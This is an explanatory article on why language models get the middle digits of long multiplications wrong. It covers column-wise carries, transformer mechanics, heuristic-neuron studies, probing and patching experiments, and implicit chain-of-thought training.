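# How language models attempt multiplication and why exact products break down

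## What an exact product requires of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one piece at a time. When asked to multiply two numbers, it may write out its working, call a calculator program, or give the answer directly. Direct answers to long multiplications are mostly wrong. When a model directly multiplies two four-digit numbers, its answer tends to begin and end with correct digits but have wrong ones in between.

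Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, measured accuracy at each digit position in the answer. They trained two openly available models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to multiply numbers with three to five digits. Accuracy was above 95% at both ends of the answer but fell to about 10% in the middle, roughly the rate expected from random guessing. The drop was largest for the longer numbers, and the pattern persisted with ten times as much training data.

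Accuracy falls sharply as the numbers get longer. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 100 plain questions of each size. It got 97 right with two-digit numbers, 60 with three digits, 6 with four and none with five. Newer models have improved a little. Without written reasoning, most now pass 90% on three-digit problems, but the most capable models still fail on five-digit ones, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026). Models of 2026 that reason before answering do much better. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test updated in June 2026, reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got 35 out of 35 on numbers of up to nine digits, but it doesn't list the settings for reasoning or tools.

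An exact product is an answer with every digit correct. Exact-match accuracy is the share of problems with an exact product, and digit accuracy is the share of individual digits that are correct. These two measures can differ greatly. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on four-digit problems, showing it only the two numbers and the final answer. This is answer-only training, which they call standard fine-tuning although their network started from scratch. The network got about 81% of the digits right and about 1% of the products.

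### The arithmetic, column by column

Number the digits of the first factor a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, starting from the units, and do the same with b for the second factor and c for the answer. A partial product is one digit times one digit, a_i × b_j. Since a_i counts units of 10^i and b_j units of 10^j, their product belongs in column i + j of the answer. Long multiplication on paper collects the partial products into rows first (8331 × 5 = 41,655 is a row) and adds the rows afterwards. Bai and colleagues go by columns instead, which suits a model that has to produce one answer digit at a time:

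- column sum: s_k = Σ a_i b_j, over all pairs with i + j = k
- column total: ĉ_k = s_k + r_{k−1}
- answer digit: c_k = ĉ_k mod 10
- carry to the next column: r_k = ⌊ĉ_k / 10⌋, with r_{−1} = 0

The term r_{k−1} is the carry-in, the amount column k receives from the column on its right. "Mod 10" keeps the last digit of the column total, and the half-brackets mean "round down", so a total of 49 gives the digit 9 and a carry of 4 to the next column. Here is 8331 × 5015 in full.

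| Column k | Partial products | Column sum | Carry-in | Column total | Answer digit | Carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3×5 + 1×1 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 8×1 + 3×0 + 3×5 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 8×0 + 3×5 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 8×5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
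| 7 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Reading the answer digits from the bottom up gives 41,779,965. Each step requires only the times table and some small additions. The difficulty is that a given digit can depend on many of these steps.

### Why the ends come easily

The final digit, 5, depends on only one partial product, 1 × 5. Every other partial product is a multiple of ten, so it doesn't affect the units digit.

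A rough estimate gives the leading 4, since 8000 × 5000 is 40,000,000. But knowing only the 8 and the 5 leaves the product anywhere between 40 and 54 million, so the first digit could still be 5. Two digits of each number show that it is 4, because the product must lie between 8300 × 5000 and 8400 × 5100, or 41.5 and 42.84 million. A third digit of each narrows the range to between 41.73 and 41.87 million, so the second digit of the answer is 1 and the third is 7 or 8. Working from the left therefore requires roughly one more digit of each factor for each digit of the answer.

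Column 3 has no such shortcut. Its four partial products involve all eight digits of the two factors, and its carry-in depends on the six partial products in the columns below, which makes ten out of sixteen. Substituting the formulas into one another shows how much each column contributes:

ĉ_3 = ⌊s_3 + s_2/10 + s_1/100 + s_0/1000⌋ = ⌊48 + 1.8 + 0.16 + 0.005⌋ = ⌊49.965⌋ = 49

The lower columns contribute less and less, as Bai and colleagues also point out, but because of the rounding, even a tiny contribution can change a digit of the answer. Changing one digit of the problem to make it 8341 × 5015 gives 41,830,115. The 41 at the front and the 5 at the back stay the same, but all five digits between them change. The sum in column 3 is still 48, because the altered digit is multiplied by zero there. But the expression in the brackets rises from 49.965 to 50.115, so the carry-in is 2 instead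 of 1 and the answer digit changes from 9 to 0.

This is what the literature means by a long-range dependency: to produce one output digit, the model has to combine information from many separated positions in the input. Bai and colleagues state it for multiplication as the requirement that c_k use every partial product with i + j ≤ k. (The word "range" is in dispute: *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the distance comes from how people lay the numbers out and not from multiplication itself.)

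A model that estimates will get the leading digit right nearly every time without carrying anything, even though that requirement, taken literally, makes the leading digit the hardest, since it sits at the end of the whole chain of carries. Most products aren't close to a boundary where a small change would alter the leading digit, but some are. For example, 3162 × 3162 is 9,998,244 and 3163 × 3163 is 10,004,569, so changing the last digit of the factors changes the first digit of the product. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) gives a twenty-digit case of the same kind.

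A trained network's accuracy matches this account quite closely. Qiu and colleagues trained a single-layer network on five-digit problems, and it got no product entirely right. Its accuracy at each of the ten answer digits, from left to right, was as follows.

| Answer digit | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial products in its column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
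| Accuracy (to the nearest %) | 91 | 40 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 33 | 100 |

A one-layer network is very small, and stronger networks get more digits right before accuracy dips. Bai and colleagues' two-layer answer-only network, trained on four-digit problems, learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ almost at once and c₂ some time later, but never learned c₃ to c₆.

"Right at both ends" describes models that researchers have trained on multiplication. Gambardella and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Mistral-7B without further training, using two solved examples in the prompt, and found that the models predicted the first digit much more reliably than the last. On five-digit problems, Mistral-7B gave the correct first digit an average probability of 0.99 and the correct last digit only 0.22. This is strange, because finding the last digit takes only one times-table fact. Giving the model all the preceding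 digits of the correct answer raised the 0.22 to 0.55, even though they aren't needed to calculate the last digit. Some of the failure may have little to do with multiplying. The answer to 592 × 392 has six digits, but Llama 2's most common output in the sixth place was the end of the number. The averages come from only ten problems per size, so the gap between them is more reliable than the exact values.

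### Carries in addition and in multiplication

Long addition also involves carries, and researchers understand models' mistakes there better. Unlike in multiplication, each carry is only 0 or 1, because two digits and a carry-in add up to at most 19. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found that when frontier models add two long numbers, many of their errors come from carrying when a column's digits add up to 9 or failing to carry when they add up to 10. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were of this kind.

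Distance also matters less in addition. An incoming carry changes a column's outgoing carry only if the column's own digits add up to exactly 9, which happens one time in ten for random digits. The rest of the time, a column's incoming carry depends only on the digits one column to its right.

In multiplication, the carry into a column can be much larger than 1. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, use the example of 99 × 99, where the tens column adds 81 and 81, takes in 8 from the units, and passes on 17. Carries can be larger still with four-digit numbers. In 9999 × 9999, the carry into column 4 is 35. A model that is off by one in such a carry gets the next digit wrong, as does a model that ignores the carry.

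Bolton and colleagues gave 16,991 multiplications to five small open models and found that accuracy fell as more columns carried, except at the largest problem size, where there were too few carry-free problems to judge. They then tested whether an explanation of addition errors also applies to multiplication. In that explanation, the network holds a slightly noisy estimate of the carry and rounds it the wrong way when it lies near a whole number, so errors should cluster near whole numbers. For Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba, on two-digit problems, the predicted curve fitted the errors worse than a flat line did. Bolton and colleagues suspect that the overlapping partial products blur the pattern, so this kind of rounding error may still occur in multiplication, though it doesn't appear in the simple form it takes in addition.

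### How a transformer writes an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A token can contain one digit or several. Qiu and colleagues note that GPT-4 splits "12345 × 857" into "123", "45", "×" and "857". This is awkward because the last digit of "123" stands for hundreds here, while the last digit of "857" stands for units. Most experiments on how models multiply avoid this problem by giving each digit its own token.

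Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which also encodes where in the text the token stands. This is the internal state at that position, and the layers of the network revise it one after another. A layer contains two kinds of machinery:

- Attention heads move information between positions. At each position a head spreads a fixed budget of weight over that position and the earlier ones, and adds a blend of what it finds there to the state. This is how a 3 from the first factor and a 5 from the second can come together in one place.
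- The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"; some papers say feed-forward layer) then reworks the state at each position separately, with no access to the others.

Bai and colleagues' network has two layers with four attention heads each. Large models have dozens of layers and many more heads, but they perform the same kinds of operations.

After the last layer, the network turns the state at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It outputs one token, usually the one with the highest score, appends it to the text and repeats the process. An eight-digit answer with one token per digit takes eight rounds. The prediction slot for a digit is the position whose state the network uses to predict that digit.

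Digit order matters because carries move from the units column upward, while ordinary writing puts the leading digit first. A network writing 41,779,965 in the usual order has to produce the 4 before it has written any of the lower digits. Many experiments therefore write numbers with the units first. Bai and colleagues' network, for example, receives 8331 × 5015 as 1338*5105 and has to produce 56997714. When it reaches column 3, it can use the digits it has already written for columns 0 to 2, but these are of limited help because they omit the carries. A 9 in column 3 may come from a column total of 9, 49 or 109, which would carry 0, 4 or 10 into column 4. The network has to keep the carry in an internal state or work it out again.

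The number of layers is also fixed, so a token for an easy digit gets as many layers as a token for a hard one. Each layer can do many computations in parallel, which suits the sixteen partial products in multiplying two four-digit numbers because they don't depend on one another. But a step that depends on another step's result has to wait for a later layer, and the model can't add layers if it runs out.

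*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a network that may have hit this limit. It had six layers and about 10.6 million parameters (the numbers set during training), and it added two numbers almost perfectly. For multiplication, it learned to split the factors, write down the smaller products and then add as many as nine of them in one step, but it scored 0%. On 983 × 43, it correctly wrote 900 × 40 = 36,000 but gave a final answer of 43,992 instead of 42,269. The paper attributes this failure to the network's depth. The written traces show that the failure occurs in the final addition, but showing that depth is the cause would require repeating the test with more layers.

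A model can get around this limit by writing a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before its answer. Each token it writes gives the network another full pass through its layers, and each intermediate result stays in the text, where attention heads can retrieve it. In *are llms any good at mental math*, the 2025 edition of the informal test above, OpenAI's o3-mini-high multiplied 1,234,567 by 8,901,234 by splitting the second number into 8,900,000 and 1,234, multiplying by each part, and adding the two products. A model that answers directly has neither the extra passes nor the written results, though a training method called implicit chain of thought starts with written steps and gradually removes them until the model answers directly.

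### Looking inside the network

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a network computes carries or relies on estimates, so researchers also examine its internal states. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in an internal state, with weights fitted to bring the sum as close as possible to some quantity of interest. If the probe also works on problems not used in the fitting, the quantity can be read from the state. Bai and colleagues probed for the column total ĉ_k in the state at the position where the model predicts c_k. The column total is a sensible target because it contains both the answer digit and the carry, and computing it correctly in general requires the partial products from the lower columns.

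A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. Activation patching tests whether it does. The researcher runs the network on two problems, say 8331 × 5015 and 8341 × 5015, copies the internal state at one position and layer from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the digit in column 3 changes from 9 to 0, the answer depends on something in that state. If nothing changes, the difference between the two problems either affects the answer by another route or has no effect on it.

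## The view that pretrained models estimate and match patterns

One explanation for the wrong middle digits is that, when answering directly, a pretrained model (one trained on general text, with no special training in arithmetic) combines many partial clues about the answer instead of working through the partial products and carries. For 8331 × 5015, the clues include that the product is about 42 million, that it is odd, and that it ends in 5. Each clue raises the scores of the answers that fit it, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total. On this view, small products often come out right because few candidates fit all the clues. Long products come out right only at the ends because the clues there are good, while there are hardly any for the middle digits.

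### How accuracy falls as the numbers grow

The behavioural evidence is mostly a few years old. Qiu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 (2023) on factors of unequal length, up to five digits each. Their prompt ("What's the answer of a*b?") allowed the model to write out steps, so some of the successes may not be direct answers. The full grid is more informative than the equal-length results alone because accuracy follows the number of partial products almost perfectly. In rows below with two figures, the left one is for questions with the shorter number first.

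| Digits in the two numbers | Partial products | GPT-4 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 5 | 100, 94 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 95, 91 |
| 2 and 4 | 8 | 74, 82 |
| 3 and 3 | 9 | 60 |
| 2 and 5 | 10 | 59, 58 |
| 3 and 4 | 12 | 25, 29 |
| 3 and 5 | 15 | 17, 13 |
| 4 and 4 | 16 | 6 |
| 4 and 5 | 20 | 1, 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 25 | 0 |

The length of the answer matters much less. GPT-4 got about 97% of problems right when multiplying a one-digit number by a five-digit number but 60% when multiplying two three-digit numbers, although both kinds of problem have five- or six-digit answers.

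A model that ran the full procedure with occasional errors would also do worse with more partial products, but its accuracy should fall more gradually. If every partial product had the same independent chance of being wrong, 60% accuracy with nine partial products would imply about 40% with sixteen, whereas GPT-4 got 6%. GPT-4 may still have used a procedure, because columns with more digits to add also produce larger carries, and the procedure could fail at those carries.

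In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues (2023) argued from behaviour of this kind that models multiply by matching patterns. They represented multiplication as a graph of steps, found that accuracy collapses as the graph grows, and calculated how well the digits of the factors predict each digit of the product. The leading digits of the factors help considerably in predicting the leading digit of the product, and the last digits determine the last digit completely. Models often got these two digits right even when the whole answer was wrong.

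Deng and colleagues use a similar measure, subgroup quality, which is how nearly a few chosen digits of the factors determine one digit of the answer. Their example is 48 × 39 = 1872. The 8 and the 9 alone determine the final 2. The 4 and the 3 determine the leading 1, because they put the product between 1200 and 1911. But the 7 depends on 8 × 3, 4 × 9 and the carry from 8 × 9, and no two digits come close to determining it. With longer factors, the quality for the middle digits stays very low until the chosen set includes many more digits. A learner that picks up the rules that need the fewest digits first will therefore get the first and last digits right long before the middle ones.

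A model that estimates the size of a product well may still not have learned every easy pattern. Gambardella and colleagues' result for Mistral-7B is consistent with this, since the model's confidence was much higher for the first digit than for the last.

### Neurons that respond to simple patterns

Error patterns are indirect evidence, and several different mechanisms could produce them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism inside four pretrained models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models short problems in all four arithmetic operations, such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300. They kept only problems whose answer is a single token, which for the Llama models means answers up to about 1,000. They did not train the models further, because they wanted to study the mechanism that ordinary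 training produces.

Activation patching, applied one component at a time on problems that the model solved, showed that only a few attention heads in Llama-3-8B mattered much. The most general ones each copy a single item (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the final position. The MLP layers at that position then build up the answer. A linear probe could read the correct answer only at that position, and only from layer 16 onwards.

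An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the incoming internal state, then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that activation, to the state. A researcher can therefore examine separately which inputs activate a neuron and which output tokens its vector makes more likely. When Nikankin and colleagues patched neurons one at a time, very few had a large effect. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on these problems.

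Many plots of those neurons' activations over all pairs of operands showed simple shapes. One neuron fires on additions whose sum is between about 240 and 270, and the ten number tokens its vector favours most are 250 to 259. Another fires on subtractions whose result is a multiple of 8, and its vector favours multiples of 8 such as 192, 384 and 288. These are heuristic neurons, which fire for a simple pattern in the operands or the result. Many of them directly favour the answers that match the pattern. Some neurons respond to only one operand, and their vectors often write information for later layers to use.

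For multiplication, Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons into these kinds:

- range: one factor, or the product, lies in an interval 10, 30, 50 or 100 wide
- remainder: one factor, or the product, leaves a certain remainder when divided by a small number such as 3, 7 or 13
- digit pattern: one factor, or the product, has certain digits in certain places, for example a 6 in the tens place
- equal factors: the two numbers are the same

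A neuron counted as an example of a kind if at least 60% of the problems that kind should respond to were among those that activated the neuron most. For neurons that favour answers directly, the ranking of problems also took into account how much the neuron raised the correct answer. For each operation, 91% of the important neurons belonged to at least one kind, and the researchers could identify no pattern in the rest. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so the operations don't all rely on the same set.

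The features behind these patterns appear much earlier in the network. In the first MLP layer, which processes each number on its own, one neuron fires for numbers above 100, another for numbers near 17 or 170, and another for numbers ending in 8. Since "226" is a single token in Llama-3, the model can learn such facts about it much as it learns facts about a word.

### Combining clues into a product

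The following example is an illustration, not a trace from a model. Take 34 × 27, which is 918, and suppose that three kinds of neuron fire:

- a range neuron for products from 900 to 930
- a digit-pattern neuron for products ending in 8, since 4 × 7 = 28
- a remainder neuron for multiples of 3, since 27 is one

Between 900 and 930, only 908, 918 and 928 end in 8, and of these, only 918 is a multiple of 3, so the three clues together identify 918 without any neuron having to compute it. But several wrong answers fit two of the three clues: 908 has the right size and ending, 915 has the right size and is a multiple of 3, and 888 is a multiple of 3 with the right ending. If the remainder neuron fires weakly, 908 and 918 are nearly tied.

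*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found a combination of this sort in a deployed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it adds two small numbers. One path through the network estimates the sum, another works out its last digit, and the model combines the two to get the answer. The finding is about addition, so it isn't direct evidence about multiplication.

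An estimate and the last digit narrow down a sum more than a product. The sum of two two-digit numbers is below 200, and an estimate that is off by less than 5 leaves only one candidate with the right last digit. For 97 × 86 = 8342, an estimate accurate to within 1% leaves about seventeen candidates ending in 2.

The number of products that fit both an estimate and a last-digit pattern grows quickly as the factors get larger. For 8331 × 5015, an estimate accurate to within half a percent puts the product between about 41.57 and 41.99 million. The product must end in 65, because the last two digits of the factors give 31 × 15 = 465. About 4,200 numbers meet both constraints. They all start with 41 and end with 65, but differ in the four digits between.

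If the model also had the product's remainders on division by 7, 9, 11 and 13, only one of those 4,200 numbers would be left, so clues can in principle determine an exact product. But these remainders are harder to compute. The remainder of 8331 on division by 7, for example, depends on all four digits. Llama-3 can store the remainder with the token for a number up to 999, but a longer number spans several tokens, which the network has to combine. Computing these remainders therefore also involves a long-range dependency, and a model limited to easily computed clues will get the middle digits right only by chance.

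### Switching the neurons off

A neuron can respond to a pattern without influencing the answer, so Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation tests, in which they disabled neurons and measured the effect. In one, they disabled every neuron of a given kind, such as those that respond to an even first operand. They then compared 100 problems that fit the pattern with 100 that didn't, all of which the model had previously solved. For most kinds of neuron, accuracy fell more on the problems that fit. It fell by an average of 29 points on those problems, from about 95%, so the models still solved most of them. Nikankin and colleagues say accuracy didn't fall further partly because each problem triggers several kinds of neuron, so others remain when one kind is disabled, and partly because some neurons don't fire on every problem they should.

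The other test is more convincing. For each problem, the researchers used the operands and the correct result to work out which kinds of neuron ought to be involved, then disabled only those. Accuracy fell far more than when they disabled the same number of neurons of unrelated kinds. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This held at every stage of training they examined, from 23,000 steps, when the model first did arithmetic well, to the final 143,000. They found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier, different method.

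Nikankin and colleagues tested how much of Llama-3-8B's arithmetic behaviour is explained by the components they had identified. They replaced everything outside those components with average values and measured how close the correct answer's score stayed to the highest score. On a scale where 0 means that everything is averaged out and 1 means the intact model, the result was 0.96 on average and 0.90 for multiplication. Multiplication needed twenty attention heads to reach 0.90, while the other operations needed six to reach 0.96 or more. These results are for the selected attention heads together with complete MLP layers. They show that the researchers found the right parts of the network, but the claim that those parts work by heuristics depends on the neuron labels and the ablations.

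Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 problems that Llama-3-8B solved with 50 that it failed. The failed problems had more relevant heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of these neurons didn't cause the errors. But their combined push towards the correct answer was smaller, which matches the near tie between 908 and 918 in the illustration. The difference was small, though, and the sample mixed arithmetic operations.

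These experiments covered only small products, which seriously limits what they can show about long multiplication. Because the answer had to be a single token, no problem went beyond a two-digit number times a two-digit number, apart from 100 × 10 and problems with a one-digit factor. Even among two-digit factors, only the smaller products qualified. GPT-4 scored 97% or more on problems of these sizes in Qiu and colleagues' grid. Llama-3-8B got 84% of the eligible multiplications right and Llama-3-70B 99%. The neurons therefore explain how pretrained models succeed at small products. The same mechanism could plausibly be at work when a model fails at 8331 × 5015, but these experiments did not test this. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model with one token per digit might work differently, since the written methods people use depend on separating the digits.

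### The same product in symbols, words and code

A collection of clues could also be specific to one way of writing the problem. For example, "34 × 27 =" might activate neurons that a word problem about 34 boxes of 27 pencils doesn't. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote each calculation as symbols, as Python code and as a word problem. Accuracy on the 2,520 multiplications with answers below 1,000 depended heavily on the form.

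| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons by their effect on the answer separately for each form, then selected those that appeared in all three lists. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined further down the lists. Disabling the shared neurons severely reduced performance in every form, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers, with the earlier layers and the attention heads left intact, preserved most of the performance. Multiplication required more shared neurons than addition.

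For multiplications that the model solved in one form but not another, Naganna and colleagues then copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired 80 to 85% of the failures on problems written in symbols, whether the activations came from code or from word problems. Copying the activations of random neurons repaired almost none. They conclude that the forms share one mechanism, and that failures occur because this mechanism is in the wrong state.

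The repair is less surprising than it looks, because copying these neurons' activations comes close to copying the answer. The neurons write the answer into the internal state, and the successful run used the same two numbers. The experiment shows that the neurons express the answer in a way that works across forms, but it can't explain how the network arrived at the right activations in the successful run, which matters for deciding whether it follows a procedure.

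The neurons' labels also shifted between forms. For multiplication in Llama-3-8B, only 20.1% of the 733 shared neurons had identical labels in all three forms. That is well above the roughly 2.4% expected by chance, and many of the others had overlapping labels, but the shifts make "this is the neuron for multiples of 3" a loose description. A neuron that responds to one pattern in symbols and a partly different one in code may be doing something that these simple labels only approximate.

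### Whether models recognise partial products without using them

Ranges and remainders don't rule out a procedure running alongside them. A more direct approach is to test whether a model that has learned to multiply relies on partial products. Deng and colleagues tried this with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. People multiply in several ways, so they prepared sets of sub-problems for four methods. For 48 × 39 these would be:

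- standard multiplication: the rows, such as 48 × 9 and 48 × 3, and the same with the factors exchanged (39 × 8 and 39 × 4)
- lattice method: the partial products with their zeros, which are 40 × 30, 40 × 9, 8 × 30 and 8 × 9
- Egyptian multiplication: repeated doublings of 48, from 48 × 1 and 48 × 2 up to 48 × 32
- repeated addition: 48 added up 39 times, or 39 added up 48 times

Deng and colleagues call all of these partial products, using the term more broadly than for one digit times one digit. They trained the models on two-digit multiplication with only the answers, and compared their accuracy on the sub-problems before and after. Then they trained the models on the sub-problems and measured the change in their accuracy on two-digit multiplication. The table shows the changes in accuracy.

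| Method | Sub-problems after training on multiplication: Gemma | Llama | Multiplication after training on sub-problems: Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +4.1% | +40.6% | −6.1% | −3.7% |
| Lattice | +6.8% | +40.8% | −10.7% | −0.2% |
| Egyptian | +3.6% | +29.6% | −9.6% | −2.7% |
| Repeated addition | −29.0% | −59.0% | −20.3% | −0.9% |

(The running text of the paper gives average gains of 17.45%, 18.35% and 10.45% for the standard, lattice and Egyptian methods. The averages of its own table are about five or six points higher.)

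Learning to multiply made the models better at three of the four kinds of sub-problem, but practising sub-problems never made them better at multiplying. Deng and colleagues give two reasons for concluding that the models recognise partial products without calculating with them. First, a model that used partial products would probably follow one method, so improvement on three kinds at once is suspicious. Second, if partial products were steps on the way to the answer, mastering them should help with the whole multiplication. They attribute the gain to learning patterns among symbols. The digits of 48 × 9 are a subset of the digits of 48 × 39, so rules that link parts of the problem to parts of the answer carry over to the sub-problem.

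The argument about three methods isn't strong. The sets of sub-problems overlap mathematically, since each row is a sum of lattice products, and every sub-problem except the long additions is a multiplication. A model that became better at multiplying by any method would likely improve on 48 × 9, 40 × 30 and 48 × 16 together.

The lack of any benefit in the other direction is harder to dismiss, but it has another possible cause. Training a model on a narrow task can damage its performance on others. In the same table, Llama's accuracy on repeated addition dropped by 59 points after training on multiplication, so it is hard to conclude much from a drop of 0.2 or 3.7 points after training on sub-problems. A model trained only on sub-problems such as 40 × 30 and 8 × 9 also gets no practice in adding the results, which is where the carries arise, so partial products could be necessary for multiplication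 but not enough.

The diagnostic measures only a model's answers to questions about products such as 48 × 9, not whether the model computes 48 × 9 internally as a step in a larger calculation. A network might hold partial products in its internal states but be unable to report them when asked, or report them without ever using them. Finding out requires examining those internal states. Researchers have done this with small models trained by implicit chain of thought, which do form partial products internally.

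As further evidence for their view, Deng and colleagues trained the same two models on altered rules, such as a × b × 4, under which 13 × 10 "equals" 520. The models learned these rules about as well as ordinary multiplication, with accuracy less than four points higher or lower. Accuracy rose by 7.1 points for Gemma and 3.8 for Llama when the rule kept only the last two digits of the product, and by 18.9 and 10.7 when it kept only the last digit. Deng and colleagues explain both results by the variety of possible answers, measured as entropy. Multiplying every product by 4 changes the digits but not the number of different answers, while keeping only the last digit leaves just ten possible answers.

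Models that fit patterns with no regard to what multiplication means would be expected to behave this way, but a model that follows a procedure could too. The last digit of a product is easier to compute by any method because it needs only one partial product and no carry, and a final multiplication by 4 adds only a little to an existing procedure. The entropy result shows which tasks are hard for these models, but not how the models do them.

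### Whether the neurons belong to digit-by-digit circuits

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, accept that models contain heuristic neurons but dispute that these are merely a collection of separate heuristics. They suggest that the neurons may be parts of larger circuits, each responsible for one digit position of the answer. For example, a neuron that fires when the result leaves remainder 4 on division by 5 responds to results ending in 4 or 9, so it could belong to a units circuit. A neuron that fires for results from 200 to 290 could belong to a hundreds circuit. Such neurons look unrelated when examined one at a time, but together they might work out the answer digit by digit.

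Their evidence comes from three-digit additions and subtractions without carries. To find the neurons for the units digit, they looked for activations that are similar whenever the units sub-problem is the same, as in 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211, which all contain 7 + 1. They did the same for tens and hundreds, and then swapped the activations of one group between two problems. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. Replacing only the units activations of the first problem with those of the second should change the first answer to 573.

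In Llama-3-8B, the swap produced the predicted mixture in 51% of additions for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. For the hundreds digit, the average probability of the mixed answer rose from 0.23% to 45.79%, while the probabilities of other mixtures barely changed. The effects were weaker in Llama-3-70B (24%, 15% and 33.5% for the same digits). This selectivity is impressive because Llama-3 outputs a three-digit number as a single token, so its output format does not require it to treat the digits separately.

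However, an average of 60% of the neurons in a Llama-3-8B layer belonged to at least one of the digit circuits for addition, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Neurons that carry information about a digit are evidently much more common than neurons with a strong individual effect on the answer, so the two studies aren't describing the same set of neurons.

The evidence linking digit circuits to heuristic neurons comes from a small follow-up by Baeumel and colleagues. They took the 20 neurons per layer most closely tied to each digit position and plotted their activations by digit. Many had patterns like those Nikankin and colleagues describe, and these tended to match the digit position. For example, a neuron that responded to even results was in the units circuit, and one that responded to results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds circuit. Baeumel and colleagues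 describe this analysis as preliminary and qualitative. It makes the two accounts compatible, but it doesn't show that all, or even most, heuristic neurons are part of a digit circuit.

None of these experiments covers multiplication, which Baeumel and colleagues leave to future work, and there are reasons to doubt that the findings would apply to it unchanged. In an addition without carries, each digit of the answer depends on one pair of digits, so a separate circuit can compute each one. In a product, only the last digit depends on a single pair. The tens digit of 34 × 27, for example, depends on 3 × 7, 4 × 2 and the carry from 4 × 7. A units circuit for multiplication could resemble the one for addition, but a circuit for a middle digit would have to add partial products from many pairs, along with a carry.

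The digit circuits for addition also generally failed to handle carries. Baeumel and colleagues replaced the activations of the units neurons in 347 + 231 with those from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If the units circuit also handled the carry, the answer would change from 578 to 582. More often, it shifted towards 572, with the new units digit but the old tens digit, because the carry came from elsewhere in the network.

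## How a model trained with implicit chain of thought computes exact products

A small transformer can learn to multiply four-digit numbers exactly if it trains with implicit chain of thought (ICoT), in which it sees written steps during training but writes only the answer at test time. Such a model gets the middle digits right, so it must handle the partial products and carries internally. Bai and colleagues analyzed one of these models to find out how.

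### From a teacher's internal states to disappearing steps

ICoT began as a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, first trained a teacher model to write out the rows and running sums of a long multiplication before its answer. (Yuntian Deng, the lead author, is not the Deng of the partial-product diagnostic above.) As the teacher writes, every layer produces an internal state at every step token. For a twelve-layer teacher and a four-digit problem, that makes a grid of twelve rows and nearly fifty columns. The researchers kept one state per layer, running diagonally from the bottom layer at the first step token towards the top layer at the last. They then trained two more networks:

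1. A student learned to give the answer from the problem and the selected teacher states.
2. An emulator learned to predict those states from the problem alone, so that the teacher was no longer needed.
3. The researchers joined the emulator to the student and trained the pair on final answers, which left it free to depart from the teacher's method.

Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of states. With GPT-2 Small, a twelve-layer OpenAI model, using the diagonal of the grid gave 100% validation accuracy on four-digit problems. Using the first column gave 30%, about what the same model reaches with answer-only training. This makes sense because the first column belongs to a mark that comes before the steps, where the teacher hasn't yet written any results.

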